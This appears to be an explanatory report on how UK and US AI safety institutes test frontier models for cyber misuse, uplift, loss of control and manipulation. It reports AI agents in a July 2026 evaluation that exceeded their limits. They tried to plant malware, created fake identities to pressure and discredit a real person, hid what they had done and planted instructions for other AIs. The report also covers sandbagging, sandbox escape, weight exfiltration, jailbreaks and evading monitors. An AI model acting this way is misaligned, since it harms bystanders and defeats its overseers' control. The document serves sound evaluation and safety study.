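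To deploy the model, the criminals connect it to hacking tools and direct it at the hospital. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tests this step on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The simulation has no active defenders and contains a deliberate route for the attacker. The two institutes concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks when someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

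The hospital can still prevent the harm by installing the patch. Security staff often have a backlog of patches, which they rank by severity scores and records of real attacks. Japan's institute proposed that they also consider which flaws AI models have exploited in tests, then check whether their own systems contain those flaws and are exposed to the internet. The institute has not tested whether this leads to better choices. The proposal still has a clear use for models like GLM-5.3, because nobody can recall them and most of the remaining protection has to come from the people who run the target systems.

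### American assessments of Chinese models

The US centre tests models for strategic reasons as well as for danger. NIST lists five focus areas for the centre, including tracking "strategic competition" between the United States and China, and shaping the international environment in favour of American AI. The centre's testing programme specifically includes "rapid-fire" evaluation of leading Chinese models.

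The first of these evaluations came out on 30 September 2025, in response to the White House's AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When openly malicious requests used a common jailbreak, a wording meant to get round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely than leading American ones to follow instructions planted by an attacker.

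Other measurements had little to do with safety in the usual sense. The centre compared prices, counted downloads and checked how often models repeated inaccurate or misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates". In a later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, another Moonshot model, the centre found that the model agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7 per cent in English, so a test in English alone would have missed most of the effect.

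By May 2026 the centre was also estimating how many months Chinese developers were behind. Its method, which CAISI (2026) applied to DeepSeek V4 Pro, comes from the statistics of school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore has an even chance of solving it. The centre finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

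The centre concluded that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with ones released only two months earlier. Much of the disagreement came from the choice of tests. V4 Pro nearly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on a public set of science questions, scoring 90 per cent against 91, but it scored 44 per cent against 60 on the centre's private programming test. The centre had committed to its benchmarks in advance, which protects well against picking favourable ones, but outsiders cannot check the private test.

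The assessment of GLM-5.2 in July 2026 found a smaller gap. Z.ai had released the model in June, and the centre judged it similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall abilities and to Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cyber abilities. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 38 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 57 per cent for its Mythos Preview. The centre tested both American models without the outer filters used in the public versions, so that it could measure their full abilities.

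It switched those filters back on for the safeguards tests. It ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers and acknowledged that Z.ai's online service might give different results. The tests therefore compared complete American products with a Chinese model that lacked whatever protections its maker adds online. The results fairly represent what a criminal can download, but they are a less reliable guide for a business choosing between two online services.

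The centre has also published results favourable to Chinese developers. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. UK AISI has tested both models too, choosing them because they were candidates for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when they were released. Cyber tests of Chinese models thus serve both public safety and American competition policy. Price comparisons and download counts mainly serve competition policy, and they take staff time at a centre with a small budget.

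## How institutes study misuse

Misuse is harm that people cause deliberately with the help of an AI system, so an institute that studies it has to study people as well as models. A model that can write exploits may help an experienced hacker very little, but it could enable someone who cannot program to carry out an attack. The UK institute starts by considering the possible attacker and then examines the model.

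### From a threat model to a report

A threat model describes who might cause harm, what they want and how they would do it. UK AISI says in its May 2025 research agenda that it works on cyber-attack scenarios with the National Cyber Security Centre, and on scenarios for other crimes with the Home Office, law enforcement and national-security agencies. One such scenario might involve a fraudster with no computing training who wants to steal a small company's customer records.

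The institute then works out which capabilities a model would need to make the attack possible. The fraudster can already write a convincing email and knows who would buy the records. He can't find a flaw in the company's server, write a program that exploits it, or get from the server to the machine that holds the records. A model that removed these bottlenecks would make him far more dangerous than one that improved his emails. The institute also tries to establish how much expertise a person needs to get a given capability out of a model, because the fraudster gains nothing from a capability that only a specialist can draw out.

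Automated tests come next because they are quick enough to run before a model's release. By May 2025 the institute had more than 80 for cyber-attacks alone, covering skills such as finding flaws, gathering intelligence on a target and developing malicious software. The tasks get harder in stages, and the hardest require roughly the skill of a cybersecurity expert.

These tests often understate what a model can do, since a skilled attacker would rephrase a request, correct mistakes and supply a missing idea. The institute therefore also uses expert probing, in which specialists in cybersecurity and AI work with the model directly. They look for the least human help an AI agent needs to finish a task and explore the limits of its abilities without a fixed script. The results better reflect what a capable attacker could do, but they depend on who does the probing, and the probing is harder to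 repeat with the next model.

The other two kinds of study are uplift trials, which compare people who have the model with people who don't, and attempts to get past the model's safeguards. The institute then tells the developer about worrying capabilities, gaps in the model's training to refuse requests, and possible remedies. For cyber misuse, the remedies include collections of prompts sorted by whether answering them would do more harm than good, which can help a developer decide what its model should refuse. The institute also shares findings with officials in Britain and the United States.

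### Why testers separate capability from safeguards

If a finished product refused a fraudster's request, the institute would learn only that the safeguards had stopped that wording on that day. Testers therefore try to measure capability with as few safeguards as possible, then test the safeguards on the version the public will use, as the US centre did with the American models in its GLM-5.2 assessment.

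The two results call for different decisions. A model that cannot help the fraudster needs little protection against him, even if it rarely refuses his requests. A very capable model needs safeguards that hold up against people determined to misuse it, and a developer that knew only the model's refusal rate would not know how strong to make those safeguards.

In February 2026 the UK institute (AISI) described an automated attack that produces "universal jailbreaks", which bypass a system's defences for many different requests. The attack worked even against the best-defended systems. Developers therefore learn more from an estimate of the time and skill needed to bypass a safeguard than from a pass or fail mark. A defence that takes an expert weeks to break would still stop a less skilled fraudster until somebody published the method.

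A developer can try to keep a model from acquiring a dangerous capability by removing hazardous material from the data before pre-training. AISI assessed this approach on open-weight protein models in October 2026. The filtering was effective and selective, but it would not necessarily survive fine-tuning, meaning further training by someone who has the weights. The institute also tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to such tools gives less protection.

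### Simulated attacks on networks

Short tests measure one skill at a time, but an attacker has to combine many skills and recover from mistakes. To study this, institutes use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent can carry out an attack without harming anyone. In May 2025 the UK institute listed more realistic ranges among its plans, and by early 2026 it had tested seven language models on two ranges it had built.

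One of its ranges is a company network with a 32-step attack, which the British and American bodies later used to test Kimi K3. The testers record how often a model finishes the attack and how many steps it completes on average. Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts, which is weak evidence by itself because the 95 per cent Wilson confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 2 to 40 per cent. The average number of steps is more informative because it also counts progress in failed attempts, and Kimi K3's average was far below those of the most capable American models. However, the steps are not equally hard, so completing 16 of them is not necessarily half the work.

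Models improved quickly on these simulations in 2026. In the spring, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview performed significantly better than earlier models. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the simulations from start to finish. In May, AISI reported that on a narrower set of cyber tasks, the length of the tasks leading models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months, and that the doubling time had shortened.

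The institute has also measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. In July 2026 it found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The US centre's estimate for GLM-5.2 is consistent with the July finding. Its estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro was longer, but covered several subjects, not just cyber.

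This lag is roughly how long defenders have before attackers can run a model with the same capability on their own computers. A software company that learns of a dangerous capability when it first appears in a closed model may now have only four months to fix its products.

Estimates of this kind depend on how testers run the models. An agent can try more ideas with more computing power, but many evaluations cap how much it can use. AISI found in summer 2026 that raising the cap changes a model's measured capability and how fast the leading models appear to improve. A low cap can make a model look safer than it is, because attackers with money can use more computing power than the test allowed. The wrong software settings had a similar effect in the first Japanese test of GLM-5.3.

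Cheating can make an evaluation overstate an agent's ability, because an agent that finds the answer by a shortcut gets credit for a skill it hasn't used. The institute found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to read records of what the agents did as well as check their scores. In another cyber evaluation, agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission, so the test itself became a case to study in research on loss of control.

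### What a high score leaves open

Even an accurate score measures performance only on the tasks in the test. According to a NIST post on the US centre's research, many evaluations of AI systems do not make clear exactly what they measured, let alone whether the measurement was valid. For example, a test made up of questions about networks might measure knowledge well but be a poor measure of the ability to break into a network.

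The fraudster's attack also includes work a test may leave out. He has to choose a company with a weakness the model can exploit, avoid the company's security staff, and sell the records without getting caught. The 32-step simulation has no active defenders, so an agent that sets off alarms at every step can still get full marks. If the fraudster could have found the same instructions through a search engine, a high score would overstate how much danger the model added.

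A low score doesn't prove safety either, because it may reflect a low cap on computing power, a poor prompt or a refusal that the testers failed to get round. The UK institute says it is developing frameworks that relate test results to real-world risks, so that officials can use them in risk assessments. Doing this well requires evidence from outside the test, such as police records of how criminals use AI and figures on how often attacks succeed.

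### Requests for help with crime

The UK institute has measured how readily models agree to help with crimes such as embezzlement. It worked with other parts of government to write requests for technical assistance. Some were openly harmful, such as a request for ways to embezzle from a company without alerting its auditors. Others were "dual use", meaning they could also have innocent purposes. The testers repeated and reworded the requests to create a large set, which they ran on a variety of models.

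Another language model graded each answer as "Substantial", "Unsubstantial" or "Refusal". The middle grade covers answers that don't refuse but give no real help, such as a few general remarks. UK AISI treats a high proportion of substantial answers as a sign that a model tends to comply with criminal requests and that its training to refuse them is weak. Automatic grading makes a large test practical, but the grader makes mistakes. The institute later published a statistical method for checking how reliable such graders are.

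The agenda acknowledged that the tests up to then had covered only text, measured only compliance, and given the model a single request each time. Text-only tests miss the cloned voice a fraudster might use on the telephone. Tests of compliance count a detailed but useless answer as help. Single-request tests miss criminals who begin with an innocent question and work towards a harmful one. Counting useless answers as help probably makes a model look more dangerous than it is, while leaving out voices and follow-up questions probably makes it look safer.

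The institute has since tried to make its research better reflect how crimes are committed. In early 2026 it published a framework for measuring how text-based models can assist in three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. It had also planned to analyse real usage data with developers and law enforcement, to learn what criminals ask models for instead of relying on officials' expectations.

### Measuring uplift

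An uplift study compares what people achieve with and without an AI system. The strongest design is a randomised controlled trial, which randomly assigns participants to a group with the system or a group without it. With enough participants, the two groups should be similar in skill and motivation, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the AI. The UK institute's agenda included such comparisons for cyber-attacks and crime. In the cyber studies, people with little expertise would attempt a range of tasks, some with AI models and others with only the internet.

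In a hypothetical study, researchers give 200 people who have never attacked a computer one day each to break into a practice machine. Half may use the internet and an AI model, and 24 of these 100 succeed. The other half may use only the internet, and 12 succeed. The uplift from the AI model is 12 percentage points, doubling the success rate.

Some of that difference could be due to chance. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates and n₁ and n₂ the sizes of the groups, the standard error of the difference is

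SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

The standard error of the difference between the two success rates is √[(0.24 × 0.76)/100 + (0.12 × 0.88)/100], or about 5.4 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The table compares this trial with a smaller one that has the same success rates.

| Invented trial | Successes with AI | Successes without AI | Uplift | 95% confidence interval |
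|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people per group | 24 | 12 | 12 points | 1.5 to 22.5 points |
| 25 people per group | 6 | 3 | 12 points | −9 to 33 points |

The larger trial gives fairly good evidence of some uplift but leaves its size very uncertain. The smaller trial is compatible with both no uplift and an uplift of 33 points, so it does not show that the model is harmless. If the true uplift were 12 points, a trial of that size would detect it only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five, a common target, would require almost 160 people in each group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) warns against studies that are too small for their purpose.

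A study can estimate uplift precisely and still measure the wrong thing. Kelly and colleagues borrow four kinds of validity from research in other fields and add a principle that covers transparency and repeatability. Statistical conclusion validity concerns sample size and chance. Internal validity fails if some of the internet-only group secretly use a chatbot, because the comparison then understates the uplift. Construct validity depends on whether breaking into the practice machine requires the same skills as a real attack. External validity depends on whether the volunteers resemble real attackers, who may have more patience and money, and more than a day to work.

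*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who have experience running uplift studies, describes how changing models and shifting baselines strain the assumptions behind such trials. A company may replace the model before researchers finish their analysis. The baseline also shifts as people learn to use AI and ordinary search engines begin to include AI answers. An internet-only group in 2026 is therefore not comparable with one from 2023, and measured uplift could fall while the total help available to attackers rises.

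Risk depends not only on uplift but also on how many people attempt an attack. In the invented example, a 12-point uplift would mean about 120 additional successes a year if 1,000 novices made the attempt, but only about one if ten did. The trial cannot show how many would try. For the most serious weapons, researchers also cannot ask participants to produce the real thing, so they use safer substitute tasks and have to argue that success at those is relevant.

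### What NIST asks of developers

Developers can do much of this work themselves, and the US institute has written voluntary guidance for them. NIST released the first public draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), on 26 July 2024. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which people can build many applications.

The draft has seven objectives, covering a model from planning to use. A developer should first anticipate misuse by listing possible attackers and estimating the model's dangerous capabilities before training it. It should then plan how to manage the risk, including what level of risk it will not accept. The developer should also prevent theft of the model and measure the risk of misuse by testing the model's capabilities and trying to defeat its safeguards.

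Under the remaining objectives, a developer should release a model only once it has adequately managed the risk, then watch for misuse and respond to it, and publish information about how it does all this. The draft lets the developer decide what counts as adequate, so two companies could both follow it, get the same test results and reach opposite decisions about release.

The US institute revised the text, and NIST released a second public draft in January 2025. The new draft added appendices on cyber misuse and on chemical and biological misuse, and advice for other companies in the AI supply chain. It also put more weight on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. Marginal risk is close to uplift but also includes how likely people are to use the extra ability and how much damage they would do.

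The draft called for developers to measure risk but did not settle how to run an uplift study. NIST took up that question on 24 November 2026 in an initial public draft, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until 22 February 2027. In the draft's title, as in the centre's new name, "SI" means AI.

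The new draft complements NIST's earlier draft guidance on automated benchmarks. According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, such benchmarks work best for structured tasks with checkable answers, and less well when people are part of what is being tested. Uplift studies centre on people, so agreed practices could make their results much easier to compare. At present, two teams could report different uplift from the same model only because one recruited computer science students and the other recruited people who had never programmed.

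## How institutes study loss of control

Research on loss of control is concerned with AI systems that escape human oversight. Nobody has to intend the harm, whereas studies of misuse assume that a person directs the model towards it. The term "loss of control" covers three questions, and each needs different evidence.

| Question | Usual name | How testers study it |
|---|---|---|
| Could a model escape oversight if it tried? | Capability | They set it tasks that an escape would require |
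| Does it tend to act against its instructions? | Propensity | They give it work to do and an opportunity to misbehave |
| Would the developer's precautions stop it? | Control | They attack the monitors and restrictions on purpose |

Operators can keep control of a model that often disobeys if it can't hide its actions or copy itself, because they can switch it off. They also keep control of a very capable model that never disobeys. UK AISI therefore asked its autonomy researchers to find out whether frontier systems either do not attempt catastrophic acts or are unable to carry them out. It is easier to prove that a model can't do something yet than that it will never try, but a developer that relies on inability has to repeat the tests with every new model.

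### From a feared outcome to a list of tests

Nobody can test "loss of control" as a whole, so the institute divides it into smaller events. It adapts fault tree analysis, a method from nuclear and aviation safety. Engineers start with the accident and work backwards through the events that could lead to it. They join events with "and" where the accident needs all of them, and with "or" where any one would be enough.

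Suppose the feared event is that a model ends up running on a computer its developer does not control. The model would have to get access to its own weights and copy them out unnoticed and obtain a computer to run them on. It could obtain the computer by paying for one or by taking over somebody else's. With invented probabilities of 50 per cent for paying and 20 per cent for taking over, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8), or 60 per cent. If access to the weights has a probability of 10 per cent and unnoticed copying 20 per cent, the probability of the whole event is

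P = 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.012

or 1.2 per cent. This multiplication assumes that the steps are independent, which is doubtful, because a model that is good at hacking would probably do well at both access and copying. If every model that managed the first of these also managed the second, the result would be 0.1 × 0.6, or 6 per cent. Figures like these are therefore fragile. The tree is more useful for showing where a precaution would do most good. Better protection of the weights helps against both ways of obtaining a computer, while a block on payments helps against only one.

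The institute also uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which examines how the people and programs in charge of a system send it commands and get information back. This method can find accidents in which no component breaks. For example, a monitor may work perfectly but send its alert to an engineer who doesn't read it until the next morning.

To turn such an analysis into tests, the researchers draw a directed acyclic graph, a diagram whose arrows link each capability to the simpler ones it depends on and never form a loop. They then write evaluations for the simpler capabilities, so they can see parts of a dangerous capability develop before any model has all of it.

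### Tests of self-replication and escape

The institute used this approach to study whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. In spring 2025 it published RepliBench, a benchmark of 50 tasks that run on mock infrastructure, such as simulated websites and networks. In one task, the model has a legitimate job to do, and the testers measure whether it can also copy a set of weights out of the system without another language model detecting it. AISI had published results on the abilities of AI agents in May 2024, but those results describe models that are now several generations old.

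Testing tasks separately shows clearly what a model can and can't do, but it simplifies the real problem. A model that passes four-fifths of the tasks might still fail most attempts at the complete sequence, where one mistake can end the attempt. Tests that use a mock company also leave out the suspicion a strange new customer might raise, unless the testers build it in.

More recent work has looked at the sandbox, the isolated environment in which testers run an agent. In March 2026 the institute introduced SandboxEscapeBench to measure whether agents can break out of one. In April it reported on running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite the researchers' initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, all without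 escaping the sandbox. An agent may behave differently when it can tell where it is running.

### Tendencies and precautions

Tests of propensity have to deal with rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A test of 100 runs has a less than 10 per cent chance of catching a model that misbehaves once in 1,000 runs. Testers would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance. In a million real uses, the same model would misbehave about 1,000 times. In 2025, UK AISI listed better ways of sampling such rare events among its research aims.

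A model might also hide what it can do by deliberately underperforming in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The institute is especially concerned about sandbagging because it could delay precautions until after they were needed. In December 2025 the institute published an "auditing game" that evaluated ten methods of detecting it. In April 2026 it described tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research, which matters because developers increasingly use models to do that research.

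To study precautions, the institute tests defences as well as models. It released ControlArena, a software library for such experiments, in October 2025, and in December it published an adversarial test of systems that monitor AI coding agents for sabotage. By July 2026, according to AISI, its Control Red Team was testing the internal monitors of frontier AI companies. The institute's own precautions failed that month.

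### The incident of July 2026

The institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. Agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, on a simulated network. The testers carried out 122 runs across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, they deliberately gave the agents open internet access to let them download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Both choices were standard for the institute's cyber tests at the time.

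Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, most of them from one sustained line of activity by a single agent.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

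The zero in the last row is weak evidence that the other models are safe. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaves in a quarter of its runs would get through nine without misbehaving about one time in 13.

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent researched the project's maintainers, the volunteers who decide which changes to accept, then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. SC World identified the project as myNetwork and reported that a 24-year-old outsider, Sinan Can Demir, warned the maintainer that the change contained malware. The agent responded by trying to hide what it had done and using a fake account to discredit Demir. The maintainer rejected the change.

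The agent also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. It planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and material it had left behind, although the testers had meant these runs to be independent.

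On the morning of 28 July, general monitoring alerted the institute's security team to data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code change. They stopped all related evaluations, and within an hour of the alert had ended every run and isolated the machines. They then checked all 122 runs with automated scans and by hand. The institute told GitHub and other affected parties, worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left, and published its account on 4 August. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

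The institute had given the agents the internet connection, so they had not escaped from the sandbox. Staff could shut them down as soon as they knew, so the agents did not permanently escape human control either. But the activity had gone on for up to three days by then, and AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The incident also weakens the view that this risk is purely speculative, because no one had told the agents to deceive anyone.

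The institute attributes the misbehaviour partly to a mistake in the prompt, which in some runs led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the mistake can't be the whole cause. The prompt did not include an instruction to leave outsiders alone, because the institute had not thought models with alignment training needed one. Its staff had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

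The institute now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and it is adding detailed network controls to its cyber ranges. It is introducing monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions as they happen, and extra checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. It is also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed. On 1 October it published an update on its security changes and the work that remained.

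### Why the agent continued

Better security limits the damage an agent can do but does not explain why it attacked someone. During the original run, Mythos 5 had referred to its human targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the model had made an honest mistake.

The researchers used compaction, in which the system replaces an agent's record of its work with a summary when the record gets too long for the agent to process, and the agent continues from there. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added statements that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns in a simulation without internet access. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked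 whether an attack would harm a real person.

After about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and outside the task. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 added statements. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model still attacked in three of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 4 to 30 per cent, and even 4 per cent is high for an action that was directly prohibited.

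Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The exception was Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other models, because they started from a summary of work in which Mythos 5 had already prepared the attack. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions also depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

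The investigators also read the models' chains of thought, the working that a model writes out before it acts. This text mentioned possible real-world harm in 11 to 57 per cent of the runs where a model attacked, depending on the model. The investigators listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file.

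Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", probably in favour of finishing the task. The one-sided errors support this interpretation. So does the fact that less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these errors, which rules out a simple lack of ability. They have weaker evidence about the cause, which they suspect is training that rewards task completion too strongly. They did not have the information about Anthropic's training needed to test this.

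### One hundred simulated attacks

The same researchers built a larger evaluation to check whether the incident was isolated. They wrote 100 scenarios in which a model works on a simulated cybersecurity challenge with a specified target and has already failed several times. They recorded how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason stated when it did not | Stated that its tool results were fabricated |
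|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
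| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

The two models that scored zero may have behaved well for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that it would be difficult. A model like GPT-5.5 might attack more often when an attack is easier, and GPT-5.5 did attack in the recreation of the July incident, where the preparation was already complete. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because many of its runs ended early when they reached the limit on how much text the model could process.

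### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a simulation may do things it would not do to real people, so a test could overstate the danger. GPT-6 Astra's figure of 32 per cent is hard to interpret because the model usually wrote that its tool results were invented. It still broke the rules of its task, but it might behave differently on the real internet.

The opposite error occurs when a model behaves well because it realises that it is being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2 per cent of its runs, but it correctly identified the purpose 45 per cent of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. Later Anthropic models attacked far less but also suspected an alignment test far more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the drop in attacks came from better alignment.

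The July incident also shows that a model's behaviour can be harmful even when the model says its surroundings are simulated. Mythos 5 wrote that its targets were part of the exercise while it was contacting real people. Anthropic found four other incidents, all in evaluations built by one partner, in which Claude models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access but were on the open internet because of a misconfiguration. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

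Simulated tests are better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. If a model attacks 60 times in 100 runs and rarely suspects that its conduct is being tested, that is good evidence of a dangerous tendency, at least in cybersecurity tasks. The absence of attacks is much weaker evidence of safety when the model often suspects such a test. Both conclusions depend partly on the model's chain of thought, which may not accurately reflect how it reached its decision. The chain of thought can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic judged that one of its monitors would probably have missed a similar incident because the model's false reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

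A short test can also cover only a limited range of behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of an earlier Mythos model. The most concerning behaviour appeared only after this review, while staff were using the model under monitoring. The think tank concludes that tests before release are still necessary, but that developers should rely more on gradual release, live monitoring and good incident handling.

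### The American practices for incident readiness

The US centre's main contribution to this subject is a set of ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, published in October 2026 with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The table compares its five stages with what the UK institute did in July, before the practices were published.

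| Stage | Recommended practices | UK institute in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; trained staff and response plans | Open internet access and no instruction to leave outsiders alone |
| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity; checks that the monitors work and are secure | General security monitoring caught the activity after up to three days |
| Respond | Collecting and analysing evidence; shutting down undesired activity | Staff ended all runs within an hour of the alert and reviewed every one |
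| Recover | Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume | The institute began adding network controls and live monitoring |
| Report | Coordinating with affected parties; notifying government; informing the public | It told GitHub and others affected, and published a report a week later |

The advice on preparation addresses the weaknesses the incident exposed. Operators should give agents only the access a task requires, tell them clearly what is out of bounds, and restrict their network connections to an approved list where possible. They should also limit communication between agents and build a way to stop them quickly. Security staff should expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in their surroundings. The agencies also recommend drills, a severity scale for incidents, and a channel for outsiders to report them. Demir had no such channel to the institute, because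 he could not tell whose agent he was dealing with.

The document defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits on their task or the measures that ensure human oversight. The limits may be implicit, so the July incident would qualify even though the prompt did not forbid the agents' actions. An attack would not qualify if a hacker caused it by feeding instructions to an agent. The definition extends beyond computer security to unauthorised payments and movements of machinery. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have led to a control incident but did not.

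This work addresses loss of control without using the term. The definition explicitly refers to human oversight, and *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) described the subject to security professionals as "rogue" agents. But the work covers only part of what the UK institute studies. The practices are meant to help an organisation contain an agent and recover from its actions. They do not measure whether a particular model could evade containment or how often it would try, and they set no level of risk at which training should stop. They also treat a small unauthorised payment and a lasting escape as the same kind of event, distinguished by severity, and leave the severity scale for future work.

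NIST was already studying incidents before July, and held a workshop with more than 400 participants on 14 May 2026 in response to the AI Action Plan. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report on 2 November. The report also covers attacks on AI systems, misuse and malfunctions. NIST's subsequent plans include updating its general guidelines on cybersecurity incidents and exploring new resources for model developers. Loss of control has therefore entered American guidance largely through cybersecurity, a subject already on the centre's list of "demonstrable risks".

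## How institutes study manipulation

Persuasion means changing what people believe or do by giving them reasons, evidence or appeals they can weigh for themselves. Deception means leading them to believe something false. Manipulation is influence that deceives people or bypasses their judgement. A chatbot that gives a voter accurate figures on hospital waiting times is trying to persuade her. If it invents the figures, it is deceiving her. It could also manipulate her without saying anything false, by playing on a fear she mentioned earlier until she stops thinking about the figures.

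Manipulation is hard to measure. A survey can record how far a voter's opinion moved, but not whether good evidence or a trick moved it. Fact-checkers can catch an invented figure more easily than a one-sided selection of true ones. Knowing the speaker's intent would help with a human, but a language model can produce a falsehood without intending to mislead. In its research agenda, UK AISI refers to deliberate attempts to reduce people's "autonomy of thought or action", which no survey question measures directly. Researchers therefore measure related things, such as changes in attitude, the accuracy of a model's claims, or whether a chatbot admits to being one.

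The UK institute's work on "human influence" covers three concerns. The first is overt persuasion, deception and manipulation. The second is the one-sided emotional bond a user can form with a chatbot, which may leave the user open to manipulation. The third is influence that people do not notice, where a system steers their thoughts, feelings or behaviour for commercial or political ends. The institute studies all three mainly through experiments with volunteers and has the most evidence on overt persuasion.

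### The persuasion study in Science

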